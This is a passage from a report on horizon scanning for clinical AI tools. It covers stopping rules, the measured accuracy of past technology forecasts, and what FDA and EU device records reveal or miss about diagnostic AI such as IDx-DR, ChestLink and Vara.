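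Hill and colleagues reply that health systems should agree the rules for stopping use of a tool before they start using it. A recommendation could lapse if the regulator withdrew its approval or issued a safety warning, or if a hospital failed to do the agreed monitoring. Hospitals would need contracts that let them suspend the tool without penalty. Hill and colleagues cite guidance from the World Health Organization that an organisation using such a model may have a duty to suspend it if it risks causing harm, even where no law requires it to.

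A hospital that stops using an AI tool doesn't have to go back to paper. The workshop's experts suggested that it could return to the previous version or switch to another AI tool, and that the change control plan should specify when. Returning to the previous version is a good response to a bad update if the supplier still runs that version. It doesn't help when the problem is how staff use every version, as in the hospital that relied too heavily on its AI.

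A stopping rule is credible only if the hospital can carry on without the tool, which means keeping enough staff who know how to do the work and letting them practise. That uses up some of the savings that justified the purchase. Hill and colleagues want economic assessments to include the cost of monitoring and retesting. The assessments should also include the cost of maintaining a working fallback. If a copilot is worth buying only when the hospital gives up its fallback, NICE should treat the decision as permanent and ask for stronger evidence at the start.

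## How often early warnings have been right

All four approaches depend on someone picking out the few tools that will matter. Agencies have made such choices since the 1980s, but few have checked how many were right. Some of the published checks cover only drugs. No study appears to have compared a scan of clinical AI tools with what later happened to those tools, so the evidence comes from other technologies, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

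### Scoring a scan like a diagnostic test

An agency can judge a scan the way doctors judge a screening test, by comparing its results with later outcomes. A few years after the scan, the agency can see which of the flagged and unflagged technologies turned out to be important.

The counts give four percentages. Sensitivity is the share of important technologies that the agency flagged, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged technologies that proved important. Specificity is the share of unimportant technologies that the agency passed over, and negative predictive value is the share of passed-over technologies that proved unimportant.

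In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) compared predictions by England's National Horizon Scanning Centre with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later. They knew of no earlier attempt to measure a scanning system's accuracy.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64–80% |
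| Positive predictive value | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 92–99% |

The interval for sensitivity is wide because very few of the technologies proved important. The published figures are consistent with a study of about 120 technologies in which the centre had flagged five of the seven that proved important. Flagging one more or one fewer of those seven would have changed the sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

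The 98% is also less impressive than it looks. If only about 6% of the technologies mattered, a centre that flagged nothing would have been right on about 94% of them. Flagged technologies had about a 14% chance of mattering, compared with about 6% for all technologies, which is a useful but modest improvement.

Simpson and her colleagues called the accuracy acceptable. This seems fair if a flag leads only to a short briefing, since the centre had to produce roughly seven briefings for each technology that mattered. It would be harder to defend if every flag led to a clinical trial or a staff training programme.

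They also cautioned that expert opinion is an imperfect standard and may have biased the figures. An alert may itself reduce a technology's impact, in which case the study would count a successful warning as a false alarm. The US National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) goes further, arguing that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Agencies still need to count false alarms, though, because hospitals that receive mostly false alarms will stop reading the alerts.

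### A thousand AI tools

Suppose an agency assesses 1,000 AI tools as accurately as the English centre did, and 58 of them matter, about the same share as in the 2004 study. The agency flags 41 of the 58 (71%) and misses 17. It also wrongly flags 254 of the other 942 (27%). The second column repeats the calculation for a list on which only 20 tools matter.

| | 58 of 1,000 matter | 20 of 1,000 matter |
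|---|---|---|
| Important tools flagged | 41 | 14 |
| Important tools missed | 17 | 6 |
| False alarms | 254 | 265 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 5% |

The agency is equally skilled in both columns. Its flags are worth less in the second because there is less to find.

A scan of AI research probably resembles the second column. In the review of intensive care models, 25 of 1,263 studies (about 20 per 1,000) had integrated a model into clinical practice. A tool that reaches practice may still not matter, but one that never does can't do much to help or harm patients. As AI makes software cheaper to write, the number of unimportant tools will probably grow faster than the number of important ones, which would lower the share of flags that are correct even if scanning gets no worse.

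An agency can improve its odds of being right by filtering technologies before ranking them. Elise Berliner of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality told AJMC, a managed-care journal, that its programme had scanned more than 20,000 technologies since 2010 and was following 500 to 600 at any one time. The programme kept only technologies that addressed an unmet need, which excluded drugs that merely resembled existing ones. The same rule would exclude a new AI scribe that resembled existing ones, even if it was the only one that got drug names wrong.

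Another option is to re-examine flagged tools later. If the agency in the first column does this for its 295 flagged tools after a year, with the same accuracy, it keeps 29 of the 41 important ones and 69 of the 254 false alarms. Three in ten of the remaining flags are right, but the agency has missed half of the 58 important tools over the two rounds. Even this result assumes that mistakes in the two rounds are unrelated, which is optimistic when the same staff use the same sources.

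### Predictions about drugs

In *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation*, Douw and Vondeling (2007) tested predictions made by experts alone. In 2000 they asked six Danish oncologists which of 19 new cancer drugs would affect Danish health care over the next five years, and in 2005 they checked the answers. The oncologists raised no false alarms (specificity 100%, interval 74–100%) but missed some of the drugs that had an impact (sensitivity 63%, interval 31–86%). These figures are consistent with the oncologists having named five of eight such drugs.

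Douw and Vondeling conclude that experts can tell an agency which drugs are unlikely to matter, but that it shouldn't rely on them to choose the ones that do. The first conclusion is generous to the experts, because on the same reconstruction three of the 14 drugs that the oncologists dismissed had an impact. These errors are relevant to agencies that choose by consensus, such as Canada's. The oncologists missed more than a third of the important drugs in their own specialty, and a mixed panel that has half a day to rank AI tools from every specialty has a harder task.

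Forecasters also get dates wrong. *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016) compared the dates that companies had given the English centre with the actual dates for 123 drugs that gained European authorisation between 2009 and 2013. The companies' predictions were within a month of the actual date for 44% of applications and 24% of authorisations. More than half of the predicted authorisation dates were too early.

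Doos's team found that predictions made nearer the time were more often accurate, but the gain was small for authorisation dates. Their counts imply that companies were right in 9 of 45 predictions made more than two years ahead (20%) and in about 17 of 63 made within two years (27%). Companies are the best-informed forecasters available, and the authorisation process has legal time limits. The maker of an AI scribe may never apply for authorisation, so horizon scanners may have no such date to ask for.

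### Checks on scans of devices

Evidence on devices is thinner. Spain's scanning programme covers only non-drug technologies, and *RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reviews the programme's work from 2016 to 2023. The programme identified 338 technologies in that period, about 45% medical devices and 16% laboratory tests. Two-thirds came from the medical literature database PubMed, the biomedical press or industry. In a preliminary analysis of technologies from these main sources, 31% had since received a full health technology assessment report, and the programme had identified all of those three years beforehand.

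Three years is about as much notice as research planners need, according to the 1999 British review, so the result is encouraging on timing. The result resembles a positive predictive value, and it may make the programme look more accurate than it is, since an agency may assess a technology partly because its scanners noticed it. Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues do not report how many technologies had an HTA report but never appeared in the scan, so nobody can calculate the programme's sensitivity.

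Singapore's scan has the best claim to cover AI, but Ng and colleagues checked it only against another agency's list of trends.

The compiler of the hazards list has also checked its forecasts. ECRI Institute (2015), as it was then called, went back to reports it had published between 2007 and 2010 on four technologies:

- proton beam therapy for cancer in a single treatment room
- tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography
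- a heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel
- robot-assisted cancer surgery

ECRI compared 20 early predictions with its own updates from late 2013 and 2014, and 15 (75%) had held up. All five errors concerned two of the technologies. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) reports that ECRI's researchers attributed the errors to poor information about when a product would be available, unusual licensing and reimbursement decisions, and unpredictable payment rates.

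This study measures how well ECRI described four technologies it had already chosen to write about, all of which had reached routine care by the time of the update. It therefore includes no failed or overlooked products, and its 75% can't be compared with any of the English figures. ECRI also assessed its own work, using its later opinion as the standard. The study's main conclusion, that frequent revision improves forecasts, is still sensible, and more so for software that changes every few months than for a proton beam machine.

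Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, tested forecasts from 2001, when panels of American experts estimated how likely various innovations were to be in wide use within 20 years. In 2017 and 2018, new panels that included some of the original members graded the forecasts for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. They judged 15 of 17 to be close to correct or at least "directionally correct".

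The forecasts were marked leniently. The 2001 panel had given each of five Alzheimer's innovations a 30% or 40% chance, and all five forecasts were counted as correct because none of the innovations looked likely to arrive by 2021. The panel's more confident forecasts did worse. Of the five heart innovations it thought at least 50% likely, two proved wrong. The panel had given one of those two, the replacement of catheters by magnetic resonance scans for imaging the heart's arteries, a probability of 100%.

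In 2001 the experts also failed to predict three breakthroughs, one of them the same heart valve that ECRI included in a published forecast by 2010. This supports repeating a scan, because a later scan can pick up technologies that the first could not have found.

Doos, Packer and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead, 13 of which had consulted experts. Their initial searches found only two evaluations of forecast accuracy, the Danish one and ECRI's. Doos et al. (2017) later classified the technologies predicted in the 15 studies but did not determine how many of the predictions came true.

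### Why the drug results do not carry over to AI

Early warnings about drugs are much easier to score than those about AI tools. Regulators list every drug they authorise, so an evaluator can find out which ones came into heavy use and check whether the scanners had flagged them. Software has no equivalent list because some products never go through authorisation, a problem Ormstad and colleagues also note for devices.

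Scoring a scan of AI tools would need an agreed list of the tools that mattered, and none exists. The possible substitutes would each give a different score. A list based on device recalls would contain only regulated devices, so a scan that never looked for chatbots could score 100% for sensitivity. A list based on surveys of GPs would have ChatGPT at the top, and the same scan would miss it. A list based on incident reports would over-represent tools whose errors are easy to notice. An agency could pick the list that gave it the best score, which is a good reason to settle on one before the scan begins.

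Another problem is that the experts in the 2004 study judged the size of a technology's impact, whether good or bad. A health system that wants to keep dangerous tools out needs to know how many of the harmful ones its scanners flagged. An AI tool that reports normal X-rays in three hospitals may miss several cancers and still have almost no national impact. If scanners pick technologies for their likely effect on budgets and services, they may be good at finding AI scribes and poor at finding that X-ray tool. The calculation for 20 tools in 1,000 would apply to harmful tools only if scanners were as good at spotting harm as at spotting impact, and none of these studies tested that.

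The three to five year delay before scoring also suits drugs better than devices. A drug will still be the same molecule, but most device products are updated or replaced within two years. An expert judging a tool in 2030 that an agency flagged in 2026 would often be judging a successor with the same name.

Technology forecasting in general provides some evidence on the other side. Albright (2002) examined forecasts from 1967 and found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. He argued that forecasters only had to extend a trend, because computing power was already rising and its cost falling steadily in 1967. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than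 others, though they could not explain why from their data.

This probably helps with AI, but only in predicting what it will be able to do. Someone in 2022 could have predicted that language models would get cheaper and write better notes. A hospital needs to know which products its staff will use, for which tasks, and how much they will check the output. Those things depend on prices, staffing and habit.

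Broad forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *ECRI Institute Preps Hospital Leaders on Top 10 Technology Issues to Watch* reports ECRI's list of ten topics likely to affect hospitals over the following 12 to 18 months. The list included "Pepper, the Emotional Robot" and the question of whether hospitals had room for AI on their 2017 payroll. If the forecast was about the robot, it could be checked by counting the hospitals that used one by mid-2018, but if it was about AI in general, almost any development would confirm it. The Canadian list of AI categories has the same weakness, because "AI for disease detection and diagnosis" is almost certain to matter.

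### What a scan has to report before anyone can score it

Suppose that an AI triage tool harms patients in 2028 and that an agency's 2026 scan had not listed it. The scanners may have missed it by using the wrong search terms, discarded it as outside their remit, or ranked it too low. The remedies would be a better search, a wider remit and better criteria, respectively. An evaluator can tell which one is needed only from a full report of the scan.

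Horizon scans are often incompletely reported. Eight specialists at the Innovation Observatory adapted a checklist for literature reviews to horizon scanning in four workshops in 2024, then tried it on the Observatory's own work. They could assess 17 scans among its 46 outputs from 2017 to 2024. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* shows that 20 of the 35 checklist items scored under 50%, excluding scans to which an item did not apply.

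| Item | Share of reports that met it |
|---|---|
| Criteria for including a technology | 100% |
| Sources searched | 94% |
| How reviewers selected technologies | 46% |
| Full search strategy | 38% |
| Limitations of the scanning process | 38% |
| List of near misses, with reasons for exclusion | 9% |
| Registration or published protocol | 0% |

These reports nearly always included the scan's aims and sources, but usually not the exact search. The Observatory's first AI scan was better than most because it included its search terms. The 9% figure is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to measure accuracy, because sensitivity depends on the technologies that a scan left out. The working group made reporting them optional, but an agency that expects its accuracy to be scored should treat it as compulsory.

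The sources scanners use also make early warnings harder to evaluate. One study of scanning reports on devices, tests and procedures states its main finding in its title, *Almost half of references in reports on new and emerging nondrug health technologies are grey literature*. Grey literature is material published outside journals, such as company web pages and agency reports. Web pages change and disappear, so an evaluator can't repeat such a search three years later unless the scanners recorded what they looked at and when. The checklist includes the date they last searched each source.

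Some of the gaps have good explanations. Several of the six items that scored zero concern the strength of clinical evidence, which an early scan based on patents doesn't have. The Observatory also says that confidentiality agreements can prevent it from publishing a protocol, but it could lodge a dated protocol with a third party and release it once the agreement expires. Otherwise readers can't check that the scanners kept to their original criteria after seeing the results.

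The checklist is a prototype. Observatory staff wrote it, tested it only on their own reports and published the unflattering scores. They plan to put it to outside experts next. Its main omission is that it does not require scanners to estimate how likely each technology is to matter, or to check those estimates later. A scan could therefore meet all 35 items without making a testable prediction. At one-day meetings, the American panels of 2001 gave each innovation a percentage and a 20-year limit, which made it possible to grade their predictions 16 years later.

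## What device regulators see of diagnostic AI, and what they miss

There is no agreed list of the AI tools that turned out to matter, but the FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. A scanning unit looking for autonomous diagnostics would naturally start there. The MIST framework encourages this, since the FDA's device databases are the only regulatory source that Garcia Gonzalez-Moral's team recommends.

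Anyone who uses regulatory records for early warning assumes that they appear early and contain enough detail to separate risky tools from safe ones. Autonomous diagnostics are the fairest test of that assumption because regulators are most likely to see them.

### Routes to market

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. This route doesn't require prospective testing on people, as Lee, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), so many AI devices go on sale with little or no clinical evaluation.

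If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low to moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new device type and sets rules for it, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical trials.

In the European Union, the makers of all but the lowest-risk devices apply to a notified body, a certification organisation that a national government has designated. If the device passes, the maker can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The risk classes, from lowest to highest, are I, IIa, IIb and III, and software that informs a diagnosis is at least Class IIa.

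| Route | What the maker has to show | When the regulator's records first reveal the product |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on sale | After clearance |
| De Novo | Acceptable risk for a new type of device | After the FDA grants the request |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness in its own right | After approval, or earlier if an advisory panel meets |
| CE certification | Compliance with EU device law | After certification, once the maker registers the device |

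The FDA generally keeps pending applications confidential, so a product usually appears in its databases only once the maker may sell it. Advisory panels are an exception. In August 2026 the FDA's device news log, *CDRH New* (2026), listed a public docket for Galleri, a blood test that uses machine learning to look for many cancers, ahead of a panel meeting on 23 September. That gave outsiders about seven weeks' notice, but few AI devices go before a panel.

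Some official notices come out years after the decision. In June 2026 the FDA published its order classifying machine-learning software that takes measurements from scans. The classification had applied since 24 February 2023, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026), so a horizon scanner who waited for the order would have learned of it more than three years late.

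Companies sometimes give earlier notice. The FDA can grant a promising product breakthrough designation, which brings closer contact with reviewers and priority review but does not permit sale. Aidoc announced a designation in June 2026 for First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts a preliminary report (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced one for its report-drafting software in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). These announcements are useful early signals, but companies have no reason to announce refusals, and many products never get a designation.

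### IDx-DR, from trial to clinic

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, and many people with diabetes miss the regular eye examinations that would catch the damage. IDx-DR, which its maker has since renamed LumineticsCore, lets family doctors offer the test. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, without an eye specialist looking at the pictures first. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, calls IDx-DR the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging.

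Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the main trial in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Practice staff took the photographs for the software after a short training course. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to provide the correct answers.

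Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software correctly identified 173 of them and correctly ruled out more than mild disease in 556 of the other 621. The team had recruited some people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. After adjusting for this, the team reported a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8–91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3–92.7%). Both exceeded its preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

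The software therefore missed 25 people who had the disease, or about one in eight. Using it may still be worthwhile if the alternative is no eye examination at all. The trial measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether fewer people went blind.

The FDA granted the De Novo request for IDx-DR on 11 April 2018, about three months after receiving it. Until then, the agency's databases contained nothing about the product. A horizon scanner could have found it earlier through its CE mark, which it had held since 2013, or through the trial that the company registered before recruiting began in 2017.

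Doctors were slow to take up IDx-DR. American insurers had no specific billing code for this kind of eye test until 2021. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 for AI tests for diabetic retinopathy. That count includes rival products and omits unbilled use, but it suggests that a hospital that learned of IDx-DR from the FDA in April 2018 had years to prepare.

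The authorisation also gave competitors an easier regulatory route. In 2020 the FDA cleared another autonomous retinal test, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as the predicate. A De Novo decision therefore gives horizon scanners some warning of later products, though it comes too late for the first one.

### X-rays and mammograms that no radiologist reads

The imaginary start-up whose software reports normal chest X-rays by itself resembles a real Lithuanian company, Oxipit. Its product, ChestLink, received Class IIb certification for autonomous chest X-ray analysis in 2022, and the imaging company Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. ChestLink reports the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists.

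When ChestLink was certified, the public evidence came mainly from its maker, Oxipit. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports the company's claim that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. The law firm Sorainen, which advised Oxipit on a later deal, gives the sensitivity as 99.9%. A hospital with 50,000 abnormal chest X-rays a year would have 500 of them reported as normal at 99% sensitivity, and 50 at 99.9%.

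The two figures may refer to different kinds of abnormality. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues, an independent Danish team, tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings (99.8%). In their original reports, radiologists had flagged 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 94% of the critical ones.

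This is reassuring about safety, but the tool would have saved less work than the company had suggested. It could have reported 120 of the 429 normal X-rays by itself, about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. Oxipit had claimed that it could automate 15–40% of daily reporting, depending on the type of hospital (Imaging Technology News, 2023). The study took place in one region and was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the software.

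Breast screening followed in September 2026, when Vara received Class IIb certification for software that can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads all the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The company says it set up a system to monitor each site's daily performance and changes in its mammography equipment. European screening programmes read every mammogram twice, and about 97% are normal by Vara's estimate (The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*), so both the potential savings and the number of women whose images no doctor would see are large.

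American chest X-ray software mostly does less on its own. The FDA's category for triage software covers products that move urgent images up the queue, and the only output it permits is "triage and notification." In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth tool that finds and marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but it serves as an aid to detection.

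A unit that followed MIST's sources and checked only the FDA's databases would therefore have missed the certification of both ChestLink and Vara's software. A health system might want to hear about these tools first, because no clinician is there to catch their mistakes.

### What the FDA's list leaves out

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update on 4 September 2026 (The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026)). About 97% of the devices in published analyses of the list came through the 510(k) pathway. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and that most devices on the list are for radiology. According to The Medical Futurist, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI as of September 2026, although in August it published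 a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices lags behind the agency's own databases. The newest decision in the September update dated from 29 June, so the list was 67 days behind when it came out (IntuitionLabs, 2026). The earlier delay was longer, as the FDA did not update the list at all between September 2024 and July 2025 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). The July update then added 211 devices at once (Carey, *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*). Horizon scanners can avoid this delay by searching the 510(k) and De Novo databases directly.

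The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is incomplete. The agency finds devices for it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, so it can miss a product whose summary doesn't mention AI. It sometimes adds older devices later, so the total for a past year can grow. Anyone measuring a trend should keep dated copies of the list.

An entry gives the device's name, its maker, the decision date, the submission number and the type of device. The number at least lets horizon scanners work out how long a product went unlisted after its maker applied. For instance, the chest X-ray triage tool AIMI-Triage CXR PTX has the number K193300 (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*), which means its maker applied in 2019.

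Horizon scanners have to judge a tool from its public summary, which often lacks important details. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices. They found that 47% didn't report the study design, 53% didn't report the size of the training data, and 96% gave no demographic information about the patients. A hospital with many older or darker-skinned patients usually can't tell from these summaries whether a tool works as well for those patients.

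The FDA has seen more than it publishes. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions, and Carey describes its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Under one product code, the agency had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the makers had already won clearance for similar products. Horizon scanners see only the final clearance, so they can't tell whether a product had a minor gap in its paperwork or had nearly failed.

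This is good evidence that the review catches faults, even though the public files contain little detail. If the FDA had granted the petition, the exempt products would no longer have left 510(k) records for scanners to use.

The entry also doesn't show where a tool is in use, so a horizon scanner can't tell a product used in 500 hospitals from one that nobody bought. The list doesn't track software updates either, so an entry looks the same after the maker has changed the device under its change control plan.

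Trial registries don't fill the gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The search probably missed some trials because the registry entry didn't name the product. But even if four times as many devices had registered trials, a unit that relied on registries would have missed nine in ten of the AI devices that reached the American market.

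### What recalls add

Recalls should show which authorised tools went wrong. Lee and colleagues matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a device and a recall number as one event, so one device could have several events.

Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3% of those studied). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. In 79 cases (43%), the recall came within a year of clearance, which they say is about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. More than half of the recalls were still unresolved when the study ended.

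The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Only 3.4% of the devices were recalled in their first year. In the US, a recall can also be a correction, such as a software fix, made while the device stays in use. Some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with AI, since 27 events involved physical or biochemical hazards and the FDA's list includes whole machines that contain an AI feature.

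Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6–4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4–14.6). The researchers suggest that investors push these companies to launch quickly. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units and so have more chances to discover a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

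A later study found a weaker link between missing evidence and recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, typically 458 days after authorisation. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

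Suppose the stronger result is right and a scanner flags every device without clinical validation. If 4% of validated devices are recalled, odds 2.8 times as high mean that about 10% of the flagged ones will be. The other 90% would be false alarms, which is about as good as the English scanning centre's positive predictive value of 14%. Such a flag might justify a closer look before buying, but not a ban.

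Recalls also miss errors that nobody notices. The FDA has pointed out that a patient's true condition is often unknown until after a wrong result has led to a misdiagnosis. It was disagreeing with the petitioners for the radiology exemption, who had argued that radiologists would readily spot changes in a device's performance. The problem is worse for an autonomous tool. If ChestLink reports an X-ray as normal and the patient develops cancer two years later, nobody can report a fault until somebody goes back to the old image. A clean recall record after one year is therefore weak evidence that such a tool is safe.

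### A tool with strong evidence

AI-supported mammography in Sweden has much better evidence than most of the devices on the list. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores, using the AI's marks.

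Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and caused no more false alarms. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, because a screening method that misses dangerous tumours should lead to more of them. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that the software missed many more dangerous tumours than screening without it. Earlier results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

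The FDA had cleared Transpara in 2018, more than seven years before these results. Until then, its entry on the list looked much like those of products that nobody had tested in a trial. A horizon scanner would have learned more from the trial registry, where the researchers recorded the study when it began in 2021.

However, at least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results don't apply directly to autonomous screening with software such as Vara's, which can remove that reader for normal images. A hospital manager could easily miss this difference, because both products sort mammograms by risk and both makers can cite better cancer detection.

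### Europe's database and the AI Act

Until recently, horizon scanners had little official information on CE-marked devices and relied on company announcements. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, is now partly open. In November 2025 the European Commission declared four of the database's six modules ready and made their use compulsory from 28 May 2026. These modules cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance by national authorities. Makers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on sale, and notified bodies have until May 2027 to enter older certificates.

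EUDAMED's two unfinished modules cover clinical investigations and incident reports, which would have been the most useful for judging risk. Horizon scanners can now use the database to check whether a product exists in Europe and who certified it, but it is much less help in finding out how well the product works. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for Class III and implantable devices, so makers of Class IIb software such as ChestLink don't have to publish one.

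Even regulators may not hold the full evidence. Britain uses a similar system of certification bodies. The Regulatory Horizons Council, a government advisory group, recommended in *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device* (2022) that these bodies share all their performance and safety data on AI devices with the MHRA, which would hold it centrally. The report also found very little evidence on the safety of these tools outside pilot studies.

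The EU's AI Act will also require makers of high-risk AI devices to document their training data, manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A device is high-risk if it must be assessed by a notified body, as most diagnostic software must. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028.

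The Act is unlikely to help horizon scanners much in either case. Its public register of high-risk systems is for other uses of AI, such as recruitment, and doesn't include products that are high-risk because they are medical devices. The new documents may make the tools safer, but they will go to notified bodies and authorities, and a hospital will still have to ask the maker for copies.

### How much warning the files give

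For most diagnostic AI, regulators' records give no notice before a product goes on sale. That is nearly always too late for research planners, but it can still be early enough for hospitals, because buying and installing a diagnostic tool takes time. IDx-DR had few users five years after its authorisation, and Oxipit announced a contract covering a laboratory group's European network almost three years after its ChestLink tool was certified.

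Regulators' files are most useful for choosing what to examine. If about 97% of the 1,614 devices came through 510(k), only about 50 took another route in three decades. A unit with two staff could read all of those decisions, and new kinds of tools are most likely to appear among the De Novo grants. The unit would also need to search European certificates for claims that the software works without a clinician, since the risk class alone doesn't show this.

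Evidence on how the tools perform in use may improve. Under ECRI's new contract with the FDA, hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data on AI devices, and ECRI will test some of the devices in its own laboratory. The results will appear on a public website with performance dashboards, according to a Taiwanese news report (康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*). That would give horizon scanners information that the FDA's list has never had, but at least a year after each tool is first used on patients.

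## AI assistants that reach clinicians and patients without device review

Regulators' files on diagnostic AI usually appear late, but many of the assistants that clinicians and patients use every day have no file at all. American law exempts some decision support from device rules. AI scribes often count as administrative tools. General chatbots fall outside the rules because their makers claim no medical purpose, and a state government can agree not to enforce its own rules against one product. Horizon scanners need a different source for each of these cases.

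### Decision support that needs no clearance

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
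2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Suppose the X-ray company sells an assistant that takes a radiologist's typed findings and proposes a summary with a list of follow-up options. The assistant works from text, and the FDA counts a radiology report as medical information, so it meets the first two conditions. It meets the third by offering the radiologist a list of options. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that the company explain in plain language what information the assistant needs, how the company developed and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's data. The company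 could then sell the assistant without applying to the FDA. The assistant would be a device if it also measured the shadow on the X-ray. A version that made recommendations to the patient would be a device too, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

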